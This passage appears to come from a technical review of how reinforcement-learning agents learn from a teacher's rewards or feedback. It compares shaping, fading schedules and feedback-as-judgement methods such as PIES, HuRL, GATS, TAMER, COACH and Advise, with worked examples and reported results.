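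Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake in the proof. The shaping rewards from time t onwards sum to −Φ at time t. Harutyunyan and colleagues had used the potential at time zero, which is right only for the agent's first action. For every later decision, the estimates contain the current potential, which differs between actions. To recover the best policy, the agent must choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a), using the latest Φ.

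Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Across 50 runs, the corrected method found the shortest route, but the original method failed to settle on it, even when they increased the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.5. The original paper had tested only helpful advice, which would not have revealed the fault.

However, when the advice rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without any advice. Praise makes the values in the second table increasingly negative as learning goes on. The agent's estimates contain shaping rewards from earlier, less negative potentials, but the correction adds the latest and most negative one, so the net effect counts against the action that the teacher praised.

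### Keeping the advice out of the estimates

Behboudian and colleagues then gave up on changing the reward. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the main table learns from the task reward alone. A second table, here called H(s,a), estimates the return from the teacher's advice. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + ξH(s,a)

where the weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches zero. The constant C is therefore the number of episodes for which the advice has any influence. This is one of several ways to apply feedback to the choice of action instead of the reward.

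PIES removes the second of the four conditions for unlearning, as did the agent that kept separate tables for the task and the teacher. That agent dropped the teacher's table all at once, whereas PIES phases it out. In the two-cell corridor, with a teacher who gives +1 for moving right and −1 for moving left, H settles at 1.9 for moving right in A and 0.71 for moving left. Once the task table has settled too, moving right leads moving left by 0.09 + 1.19ξ, which stays positive as ξ falls to 0.

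PIES found the shortest route on the two-by-two grid when given bad advice. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than an agent that received no advice, but the task leaves little room for improvement. The gain was clearer on the 20-by-20 grid (50 runs) and in pole balancing (30 runs).

These results depend on choosing C to suit the advice, which a real user might be unable to do. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and reported the best for each case. On the small grid, the best value was 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad. A user who doesn't know whether the teacher is right can't choose between them in advance, and a long period of bad advice delays the agent's learning even though it does no permanent harm.

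### Bonuses in a task with very rare rewards

The most demanding test of these methods so far uses *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player may go a very long time without scoring. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A program outside the game computes this bonus, so it plays the role of a teacher's reward.

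One earlier method makes such bonuses safe by subtracting them all on the last step of an episode, as the rule of zero final potential requires. Agents that used it never scored a point, although Forbes and colleagues ran each of its two versions only once. The final penalty has to offset the accumulated discount, so at γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. Agents that used a variant that subtracts each bonus one step later did learn, but they scored significantly less than agents with the plain bonus.

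Forbes and colleagues also tested a modified PIES, in which the weight ξ applied to the bonus instead of to the choice of action and fell from 1 to 0 over the first half of training. These agents did well at first, got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues conclude that the method can preserve the best policy or make good use of the bonus, but has trouble doing both.

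This resembles unlearning, but the agents kept separate estimates for the score and the bonus, so losing the bonus may not have distorted the score estimates. The agents may instead have stopped reaching places where they could score points once they were no longer rewarded for exploring. Testing a copy of the agent with learning switched off at the halfway point would help distinguish these explanations. The result is weaker evidence about PIES as Behboudian and colleagues designed it, because their version leaves the reward unchanged.

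The new method, ADOPS, keeps giving the agent the bonus but corrects it when necessary. It compares each action with what the agent's current policy achieves on average in that state, first by score alone and then by score plus bonus. If an action is worse than average by score alone, but the bonus makes it look as good as average or better, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the action looks slightly worse than average. For example, if the average is 1 by both measures and an action is worth 0.8 by score alone and 1.3 with the bonus, ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.3. If an action is at least as good as average by score alone, but the bonus makes it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. Otherwise, it leaves the bonus unchanged.

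Unlike a potential, this lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, so the bonus can favour one action over another as long as it doesn't outweigh the score. The proof assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that settles only on policies that no change to a single action would clearly improve. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tried phasing the correction in, from zero at the start to full strength at the end. With 20 runs per method, this version scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038), and all versions of ADOPS did much better than the modified PIES. The agents received bonuses until training ended, so the experiments didn't test what happens when bonuses stop during training.

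## Fading the teacher out

Permanent guidance would avoid the errors that occur when a teacher stops, but it has drawbacks, so many designers reduce the teacher's influence gradually and hope that the agent adjusts. A gradual fade makes unlearning milder, but prevents it only if the agent's estimates adjust as fast as the teacher's influence declines, including estimates for actions the agent no longer takes.

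### The cost of keeping the teacher

Reid (2020) trained a Q-learning agent to catch a randomly moving prey on a grid (*Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*). The task reward was −1 for every step before the capture. The teacher, an agent that had played 20,000 games, subtracted another 10 whenever the learner didn't choose the move the teacher rated best. The learner improved quickly, but after a couple of thousand games it levelled off below the performance that plain Q-learning eventually reached.

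Reid suspects that the teacher kept punishing small departures that were improvements. Without discounting, a penalty of 10 outweighs any improvement that saves fewer than 10 steps. A teacher that punished only the worst of the four moves did less harm but also sped up learning less. When Reid rewarded the best-rated moves as well, the agent hardly learned, perhaps because it could earn the teacher's rewards without catching anything.

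A small permanent reward can do far more damage than this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a task with three states. The agent waits in the first state without penalty and has a small chance of leaving on each step. When it leaves, it enters a middle state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move to a third state with a large reward. From there it returns to the first.

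Suppose the large reward is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result. Now a teacher adds 2 for being in the middle state, because it lies on the way to the goal. With this bonus, staying there earns 1 per step, while a full round earns only 0.21. The agent stays in the middle state forever, and its task reward averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

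Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect in their task if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They also cite an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward, which climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level. Marklund and colleagues do not discuss what happens when the teacher stops. If the teacher in the three-state task stopped and the agent kept learning, staying in the middle would bring −1 per step and soon look worse than moving on, so in this case the agent ought to unlearn what the teacher taught.

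### The corridor under a fading teacher

In the two-cell corridor, the teacher can multiply its +1 and −1 by a weight w that falls from 1 to 0. If the estimates have settled, cutting w from 1 to 0.9 makes the first error on a taught move −0.1, whereas stopping abruptly makes it −1. At any fixed weight, the estimates would settle as follows.

| Move | Settled estimate at weight w |
|---|---|
| Right in A | 0.9 + 1.9w |
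| Right in B | 1 + w |
| Left in A or B | 0.81 + 0.71w |

Moving right has the highest value at every weight, so an agent whose estimates kept up with the fade would never turn back. The estimates for moving right lag slightly. If w falls by δ (delta) on each trip, the estimate in B stays about δ/α above its settled value. For a fade over ten trips at α = 0.5, that gap is 0.2. The lag is harmless because it makes the correct move look better.

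The estimates for moving left cause the problem. An agent that always takes the highest-rated move doesn't move left while moving right is rated higher, so these estimates stay at 1.52, their value at full weight. In a slow fade, the estimate for moving right in B drops below 1.52 once w is below 0.52, and the agent turns back.

However, the teacher is still calling "colder". Moving left brings −0.52, plus 0.9 times the 1.89 that the agent expects in A, for a total of 1.18. With α = 0.5, the estimate for moving left falls from 1.52 to 1.35, and the agent goes right on its next visit to B. When the teacher stopped abruptly, the same mistake raised the estimate.

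The agent repeats the mistake later in the fade in both A and B, because each correction removes only half of the error. The table shows the total wasted steps, calculated by hand for an agent that never explores.

| Withdrawal | Extra steps in total | Longest trip |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 29 | 12 |
| Over ten trips | 25 | 8 |
| Very slowly | 13 | 4 |

A fade over ten trips saves only four steps. The right estimates lag so far behind that the agent makes its first mistake at w = 0.3, when the "colder" signal is already weak. Even the slowest fade can't get below 13 steps, but it spreads them out, so the agent doesn't wander for 12 steps at a stretch in a two-cell corridor.

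To avoid these mistakes, the agent has to retry the wrong moves while the teacher is still there. If it tries moving left once from each cell on every tenth trip, a fade over 200 trips is slow enough to keep the right moves ahead throughout, but a fade over 50 trips is too fast. The retries also take 60 extra steps in total, twice as many as the agent loses after an abrupt stop. They make sense where mistakes do little harm during training but a lot afterward.

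The teacher doesn't have to fade to zero. The earlier calculation for weak rewards showed that the agent makes no mistakes after an abrupt stop if its estimates have settled at a weight below about 0.127.

### Fixed schedules and blends

The simplest way to fade a teacher is to fix the weight in advance as a function of time. If t counts training updates and N is the length of the fade, the linear and cosine schedules are

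w = max(1 − t/N, 0)

w = ½[1 + cos(π min(t, N)/N)]

The cosine schedule starts and ends more gently than the linear one. After a quarter of the fade, their weights are 0.85 and 0.75 respectively. An abrupt stop can also be written this way, with a weight of 1 up to update N and 0 afterwards.

This kind of schedule requires choosing a starting weight and a length. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) varies both for a language model that learns from a teacher model as well as from reward. A constant weight did well at first, but the reward soon stopped rising. A starting weight ten times as high held the reward down early in training. The best schedule lowered the weight to zero at step 200, so the model trained on reward alone for the rest of the run. It beat a schedule in which the weight reached zero only at the final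 step.

Another approach increases the weight of the task reward as the teacher's weight falls:

reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × teacher's reward

With this blend, the agent in the corridor makes no mistakes, even if w drops from 1 to 0 between two trips. Moving right in B is worth 1 at every weight w, because the task reward for entering G rises by exactly as much as the praise falls. The value of moving left settles at 0.81 − 0.1w, which is at most 0.81.

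This depends on the teacher's rewards being the same size as the task reward. If the teacher gives +2 and −2, the estimate for moving left settles at 1.42 while w = 1, and an agent that never tries moving left again turns back in B once w is below 0.42. Blending also means that the agent receives no task reward at the start, when w = 1.

A designer using a potential-based reward should fade the potential, following Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials, instead of multiplying the whole shaping reward by a falling weight. None of the schedule-based methods in Bahrpeyma's review did this. According to the review, it is still unknown how quickly a shaping reward can change without making the learner unstable.

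### Replacing guidance with the agent's own estimates

Most schedules leave a gap where the teacher's reward used to be. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, fill it with the agent's own estimate. Their method, HuRL, starts from a heuristic h(s), which is a rough guess of the best return from each state. It may come from a designer or from recorded experience. The agent learns from the reward

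r + (1 − λ)γh(s')

and discounts its own estimate for the next state by λγ instead of γ. The mixing coefficient λ (lambda) rises to 1 during training, so here a higher number means less guidance. The new value of a step is therefore

r + γ[(1 − λ)h(s') + λ max Q(s',·)]

At λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. As λ rises, it looks further ahead on its own. With γ = 0.9, its effective horizon, 1/(1 − λγ), grows from 1 step at λ = 0 to 1.8 steps at λ = 0.5 and 10 steps at λ = 1. At λ = 1, only the original task remains.

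If λ rises by 0.1, the new value of a step changes by 0.1γ times the difference between the agent's estimate for the next state and the heuristic's. Fading therefore causes little error when the two estimates are close, and none when the heuristic is perfect. In the corridor, with h = 0.9 in A and 1 in B, moving right in A is worth 0.9 and moving left is worth 0.81 at every λ. HuRL avoids the third condition for unlearning because it never replaces the missing guidance with zero.

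An inaccurate heuristic can still mislead the agent. If h were 0.3 too high in both cells, moving left from B at λ = 0 would be worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, more than entering G. Cheng and colleagues show that pessimistic heuristics are safer. How a heuristic ranks the states matters more than the size of the values it gives them. In a ten-state chain with λ = 0.5, a heuristic based on random moves led to the best policy. A heuristic based on a short-sighted policy did not, even though that policy earned more than random moves from the starting state.

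Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robots, with 30 runs for each method. In a reaching task with rare rewards, HuRL learned quickly, while the standard algorithm and potential-based shaping both did poorly. The gain was small for one of the other robots, and HuRL may have settled on a worse solution for another. Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping, which they think is partly because it changes the scale of the estimates. HuRL keeps the estimates within the range of the original task.

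These experiments reveal less about withdrawing the heuristic than the design does. For the hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ near 0.95 throughout, so the heuristic had little influence even at the start.

### Letting performance decide

A fixed schedule takes no account of whether the agent is ready. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, adjust the weight by training two policies side by side, one with the teacher and one on task reward alone. The teacher's weight is

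w = w₀/(1 + m)

where w₀ is the maximum and m is a number that can't fall below zero. After each round of training, m falls in proportion to the lead of the policy with the teacher, or rises in proportion to its deficit. A rise from 0 to 9 cuts the weight to a tenth. The teacher never disappears completely, and it regains influence if the guided policy falls behind.

This lets the agent stop relying on a teacher whose advice it can't follow. In one task, the teacher can see which of two cells holds the goal, but the agent has to touch a button to find out. The teacher never touches the button, so an agent that only imitates the teacher reaches the goal half the time.

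Shenfeld and colleagues use one critic for the task reward and another for agreement with the teacher, and add their estimates using the current weight. Neither critic needs correcting when the weight changes. As in PIES, because the two are separate, withdrawing the teacher does not distort the task estimates, whatever the schedule.

In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a second learning agent sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each kind of extra reward the student can receive. It bases each new set of weights on the student's recent performance, the extra rewards the student collected and the previous weights. Bahrpeyma places this method among those that respond to performance but have no proof that they preserve the best policy. No method in the review both set weights by measured performance and had an exact guarantee of preserving the best policy.

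### Abrupt and gradual withdrawal compared

*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) compared both kinds of withdrawal. Its agents defended a simulated computer network for 500 episodes, with ten runs per method. The teacher was an agent trained for 100 episodes, good enough to help early on but easy to surpass.

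In one method, the learner received an extra reward of 2.5 for choosing the teacher's recommended action and 1.0 for choosing another action on the recommended computer. The teacher either stopped at episode 40 or cut these rewards by 10% after each training interval. Neither agent performed noticeably differently from one trained without a teacher, and all three reached a reward of about 60 by the end. The teacher gave no noticeable benefit that the learner could lose, so this result doesn't show that stopping abruptly is safe.

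The effect was clearer with action masking, which makes the agent less likely to choose actions that the teacher doesn't recommend. Performance started high and dropped as the agents began to choose for themselves. Gradual release was the best compromise, with reward starting at about 50 and falling to a low of about 40. This drop may be due more to dependence on the teacher than to unlearning, since the teacher had been making most of the choices.

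In a third method, the teacher trained the policy directly by raising the probability of its recommended action. Agents trained this way matched the teacher by about episode 20. An agent without a teacher matched it by about episode 110 and caught up with the guided agents by about episode 180. This held whether the teacher faded or stopped after three training intervals. Tholl and colleagues applied this guidance only to the policy, so it never counted as reward for the critic. They also made the agents explore more as guidance neared its end, which would help the agents correct their estimates for actions the teacher had discouraged.

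### A teacher that leaves when the student catches up

In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of withdrawing the teacher. They trained language models to do household tasks, shop online and run science experiments in text-based simulations. The student had 7 or 14 billion weights, and its teacher was a smaller model, with 1.5 or 3 billion, already trained on the same tasks.

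The student learned from task success through a method called GRPO. The student attempted each task eight times, and GRPO made the attempts that did better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Early in training, all eight attempts often failed, and the student learned nothing from them through GRPO. The teacher supplied a signal for every token (a word or part of a word) the student wrote, based on how much more or less likely the teacher was than the student to write it. This process, called distillation, trained the student to resemble the teacher.

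Huang and colleagues first measured when a teacher helps. They took eight copies of a 3B student, saved at different stages of training, and trained each for 15 more updates, with and without a 1.5B teacher.

| Teacher's lead over the student, in points | Effect of the teacher on success, in points |
|---|---|
| 41.3 | +14.1 |
| 19.0 | +5.2 |
| 9.6 | +2.2 |
| −0.8 | −3.0 |
| −9.9 | −20.8 |

The teacher became harmful at about the point where the student caught up. Their scheduling method, GATS, therefore sets the teacher's weight to

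w = max(1 − M_S/M_T, 0)

where M_S is the student's average success over its last five updates and M_T is the teacher's average at the end of its own training. If the teacher succeeds in 60% of tasks and the student in 30%, the weight is 0.5. Once the student reaches the teacher's level, the teacher leaves permanently, even if the student later gets worse. With the 1.5B teacher and the 7B student, this happened after 29 to 52 of the 150 updates, depending on the environment.

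The next table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over five test sets. The preset fade is an earlier method called ATOD, which also adjusts the teacher's influence from turn to turn.

| Training | 1.5B teacher, 7B student | 1.5B teacher, 14B student | 3B teacher, 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 52.97 | 61.93 | 52.97 |
| Permanent teacher | 39.11 | 40.94 | 51.20 |
| Preset fade | 49.69 | 47.66 | 61.20 |
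| GATS | 64.84 | 66.30 | 64.74 |

The 1.5B teacher averaged 40.89%, so a permanent teacher kept both students close to its level. With GATS, success during training kept rising after the teacher's guidance ended and passed the teacher's level in all three environments. In the 3B-to-7B setting, GATS kept its advantage over training without a teacher even when Huang and colleagues counted the computing time for training and running the teacher.

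They also replaced the GATS rule with fixed schedules for the 1.5B teacher and 7B student, and averaged success over three of the test sets. GATS scored 69.70%. With a fade length of 80 updates, a linear fade scored 63.54%, a cosine fade 62.15% and an abrupt stop 57.20%. This seems to favour gradual withdrawal, but the abrupt version also gave the student twice as much total guidance as the linear one, from a teacher the student should have outgrown. *GIFT* (2026) compares similar ways of withdrawing a teacher and warns that its own schedules also differ in total exposure.

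A linear fade over 20 updates scored 68.32%, close to GATS, so GATS may help mainly by finding a good fade length without a search. The differences between schedules are also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues trained each model only once, though they tested it three times. On the science tasks, linear fades over 20, 40 and 60 updates scored 47%, 30% and 45%. The dip at 40 updates looks more like chance than an effect of the schedule.

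GATS students apparently lost little or nothing when the teacher left. One likely reason is that they stored no estimates of return that could end up too high. GRPO has no critic and compares each attempt with the average of its own group, calculated afresh each time, so no estimate carries over from when the teacher was present. The teacher's signal was also a separate term in the training objective, not part of the reward. The first two conditions for unlearning were therefore absent. This explanation is an inference, since Huang and colleagues did not train the same students with a critic or with the teacher's signal added to the reward.

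## Reading feedback as a judgement instead of a reward

When a teacher says "good", an agent can treat it as a reward or as information about the move it has just made. The teacher's rewards stop when the teacher leaves, but the information is still true, so an agent that stored the feedback as information doesn't need to revise what it learned.

### Two readings of silence

Suppose a teacher gives 1 for the best move in a cell and 0.6 for an acceptable one, and the agent counts only the next reward (γ = 0). Its estimates settle at 1 and 0.6, so it chooses the best move. Then the teacher stops giving feedback. An agent that treats silence as a reward of zero, with α = 0.5, lowers its estimate for the best move to 0.5 the next time it makes that move, then switches to the acceptable one. An agent that treats silence as no new information skips the update, so its estimates stay at 1 and 0.6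 however long the silence lasts.

So an agent can unlearn even if it ignores the future. To avoid this, it has to treat a missing signal differently from a signal of zero. Whether that makes sense depends on what teachers mean by their feedback.

### What people mean by praise

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs. Each dog had to walk from the bottom left of a three-by-three grid to a house at the top right. The correct path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were a garden the dog had to avoid. Each person saw 24 separate moves by different dogs and responded to each on a scale from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

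Someone who meant these responses as rewards would make sure that a dog couldn't earn more by walking in circles. Yet a dog that followed the path almost to the house, cut back through the garden and started again would have collected an average of 1.20 per lap. Only one of the 39 people gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed these responses and added new experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They used people's own answers about what a dog would prefer, such as whether it would choose two scoldings and four praises over nothing. By those answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that made at least one loop better for the dog than nothing. So they knew what the dog would like, although they may not have put the separate moves together into a loop. The type of feedback made little difference.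 When 40 people could choose only physical responses (shock, tap, rub or biscuit), 36 rewarded a loop, compared with 35 of 40 who could only scold or praise.

This also explains why an agent with little foresight is easier to teach. At γ = 0, the value of a move equals the feedback for it, so an agent that maximises reward chooses the same moves as one that treats feedback as a judgement of whether each move was correct. At γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 people gave feedback that would have led a reward-maximising dog to walk in a loop.

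Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts, but another 16 rewarded steps onto the path even when the dog was walking away from the house. They seem to have meant that the dog was allowed to stand there. An agent that read this feedback as a judgement of the move would wrongly learn that walking away from the house was correct.

The next experiments tested whether people stop rewarding a dog that has learned the route. Thirty-seven people trained one dog for eight days. Its moves were fixed in advance, so it improved whatever they did, took the perfect route on days six and seven, and walked the garden loop on day eight. People still gave it 0.67 for the loop on average. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog was perfect for seven days before walking the loop, and people gave it 0.19 for the loop, which is not significantly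 different from zero. Praise for correct moves along the path fell by about 0.05 a day, but was still about 0.4 on the day of the loop.

This decline is what we would expect if people meant their praise as a reward and were weaning the dog off it, as Ho and colleagues suggest some were. As evidence that the praise was communication instead, they point out that a teacher using it as a reward could have removed the loop much sooner by cutting the praise. The decline is a problem for the learner under either account. If the learner treats smaller praise as a smaller reward, it gets negative prediction errors on the moves it does best, while the teacher is still there.

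### TAMER learns to predict the teacher

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER, the program they later used in their experiments on positive circuits. It keeps a model Ĥ(s,a) of the feedback it expects for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. In a simple table, the update would be

Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α[h − Ĥ(s,a)], only if h is not zero

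where h is the feedback the trainer has just given. Knox and Stone skip the update at h = 0 because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped because the agent is good enough. The rule has no term for future reward. It leaves foresight to the trainer, who has presumably considered where a move leads before praising it.

People take time to react, so their feedback may refer to an earlier step. In the hill-driving task, Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and TAMER assumed that each key press referred to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. It divided the credit among the steps in that window. A step wholly inside the window received 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

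Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. In their third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average. The best earlier fast-learning method cleared 5 lines in its third game and took 120 games to reach 50. Two slower methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games.

Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. From then on, most agents played with a fixed policy, so their scores varied only with the random sequence of pieces. Earlier programs that learned value estimates for Tetris lost more than half of their peak score when they kept learning.

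TAMER's agents kept their skill after the trainer left because they also stopped learning, as if someone had set α to zero, though they start learning again if the trainer comes back. But they also keep the trainer's mistakes, whereas an agent that is still learning from task reward can correct its errors. In Mountain Car, where 19 people trained agents, TAMER did better over the first five attempts than a well-tuned agent learning from task reward, and the two were about equal after that.

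### COACH treats feedback as a comparison

TAMER keeps what it has learned when the teacher stops giving feedback, but it can abandon a correct behaviour when the teacher's praise becomes weaker. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They taught it to stay put when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards that TAMER added together, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

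The single reward was lower than TAMER's prediction, so the trainer's praise made the robot unlearn a correct action. For example, if the model predicts 4 for staying and 3 for driving, a reward of 1 at α = 0.5 cuts the prediction for staying to 2.5, which is below the prediction for driving.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that TAMER wrongly assumes people give an action a fixed score. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. On its first two attempts, the dog behaved badly for one group, acceptably for another and well for the last. On the third attempt, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of that route 9.8 on average, those who had seen an acceptable one gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good one gave it −10.8.

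Their method, COACH, therefore reads feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent usually does:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average return from following that policy from state s. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and none of them leads back to the same state. Their advantages depend on how often the current policy chooses each action.

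| The agent's usual action | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle one | Advantage of the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Middle | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Best | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A teacher who follows this table praises the middle action at first and criticises it later. Their praise for the best action shrinks to zero as the agent adopts that action. If the teacher then stops responding because they are satisfied, the correct feedback is zero, which matches their silence.

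COACH stores no value estimates. It adjusts the numbers that control the policy, written θ (theta), by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where f is the feedback, π(s,a) is the probability of the action taken, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which θ must change to raise that probability fastest. If the agent has two actions and starts with an even chance of each, praise of 1 for one of them at α = 1 raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.73 under the usual softmax rule, with one adjustable number for each action. A second praise raises it to 0.82. If f is zero, the change is zero, and the probability stays at 0.82.

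Many learning systems adjust their policy using a prediction error that a critic computes from rewards. COACH replaces that error with the teacher's feedback, so it treats silence as an error of zero rather than a missing reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. Real feedback doesn't quite match the advantage. When a dog repeats its usual route, the advantage is zero, yet people who saw the acceptable route for the third time gave its first step −18.3. The experiment shows that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but not that it equals the advantage. The praise that Ho and colleagues measured after a week of perfect performance doesn't match the advantage either. Extra praise for a correct move doesn't harm COACH, but praise for a step in the wrong direction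 would strengthen a mistake.

COACH learned five behaviours on the robot in less than two minutes each, choosing an action every 33 milliseconds. Feedback of 1 mainly affected recent actions, and its influence fell to about a fifth for an action one second earlier. Feedback of 4 also affected much earlier actions. The trainer used a ball to lead the robot to a cylinder, then gave feedback of 4 to reinforce the whole approach at once. Afterwards, the robot found the cylinder without the ball.

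TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several lessons. When the robot had to alternate between the ball and the cylinder, training on the cylinder made it forget part of what it had learned about the ball. It also failed to learn from being led by the ball, because TAMER can't apply a reward to a long stretch of earlier actions. However, one of the researchers did all the teaching, using strategies that COACH was designed for. Some recent support comes from the cyber-defence agents of Tholl and colleagues. When the teacher had changed only the policy, these agents coped equally well whether the teacher withdrew gradually or abruptly.

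### Policy shaping counts the evidence

COACH leaves the agent with a changed policy but no record of how much praise stood behind it. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, keep that record. Their algorithm, Advise, counts how often the teacher has called an action right or wrong. It also needs an estimate C of how reliable the teacher is, meaning the probability that any one label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a good one is

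C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

| "Right" minus "wrong" labels | Teacher correct 80% of the time | Teacher correct 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.73 |

When the teacher gives no feedback, no label is added, so the probability stays the same. The agent also learns value estimates from the task reward alone and uses them to get a second probability for each action. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

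Suppose the teacher has once called moving right correct, with C = 0.8, and the agent's own experience gives moving right a probability of 0.3 and moving left 0.7. Multiplying the two sources gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for right and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for left, so the agent moves right 63% of the time. If later experience raises the probability for moving left to 0.99, it moves right only 4% of the time. The label still counts as much as before, but the agent now has better evidence. An isolated mistake by the teacher therefore doesn't last, whereas in TAMER it would.

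A teacher who repeats a mistake can mislead the learner. The formula treats each label as independent, so at C = 0.8, ten "right" labels for a move give odds of about a million to one that it is right. As Cederborg and colleagues point out, however, a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. They scored each method by how much more reward it collected over 300 games than an agent without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible. With a correct label after every move in Pac-Man, Advise scored 0.77, adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.54, and adding it to the estimates only when choosing an action scored 0.58. In Frogger, the scores were 0.45, 0.11 and 0.16, in the same order.

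When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as an agent without a teacher, while the other methods did worse. But Advise had been given the true value of C, while the others kept settings chosen for a perfect teacher. When the teacher labelled half the moves and 80% of the labels were correct, Advise did best in Frogger but worse than both other methods in Pac-Man.

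The rival methods also reduced the teacher's influence by a fixed amount over time. In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 labelled states, this made their feedback almost useless, because the influence faded before the agent could use it. Advise still helped there. It bases the teacher's influence on the number of labels, so it doesn't need a schedule for reducing it.

### When silence does carry information

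The teacher in those tests stayed until the end. Cederborg and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when the teacher stops, because their 26 human teachers finished before the agents began to learn. The teachers labelled recorded Pac-Man moves, and each agent then played 1,000 games with the labels fixed. The figures are average scores over those games.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
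|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People taught better than the program because they accepted several ways of winning, while the program marked good moves as bad if they didn't belong to its own strategy. The agents eventually learned to win with or without labels. The labels raised their scores while they were learning, and the teachers' absence didn't lower them.

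Since people had left 30% of the moves unlabelled, Cederborg and colleagues also tried counting silence as "good", counting it as "bad" and ignoring it. Counting it as "good" worked best, even when people had been told that silence would mean "bad". This may be partly because the recorded play was better than random. An agent told that every recorded move was good also did better than one told that every move was bad.

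So ignoring silence can waste information while a teacher is watching. Once the teacher has left, counting silence as approval is dangerous, because the agent then treats whatever it does as approved. At C = 0.7, the value used in this study, ten unobserved repetitions of a mistake would count as evidence that the action was right, at odds of nearly 4,800 to one. An agent can count silence as approval only if it knows whether anyone is watching.

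### Eight ways to add a task reward

TAMER's model can still guide an agent that has started learning from the task's own reward. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compared eight ways to do this in Mountain Car, where the agent gets a reward of -1 for every step before it reaches the top. The trainers had already stopped giving feedback, so the agent used a fixed model from either a typical trainer or the best of 19. It learned by Sarsa for 500 episodes, and each result is an average over at least 30 runs.

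| Use of the predicted feedback Ĥ | Fades? | Total reward compared with Sarsa alone |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the reward | Yes | Higher |
| Give it to the agent as an extra input | No | Lower |
| Use it to set the starting estimates | No | Little different |
| Add it to the estimates for choosing and for learning | No | Higher |
| Offer "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | No | Higher with one model, lower with the other |
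| Add it to the estimates only for choosing | Yes | Highest |
| Let TAMER choose some of the actions | Yes | Second highest |
| Turn it into a potential | No | Little different |

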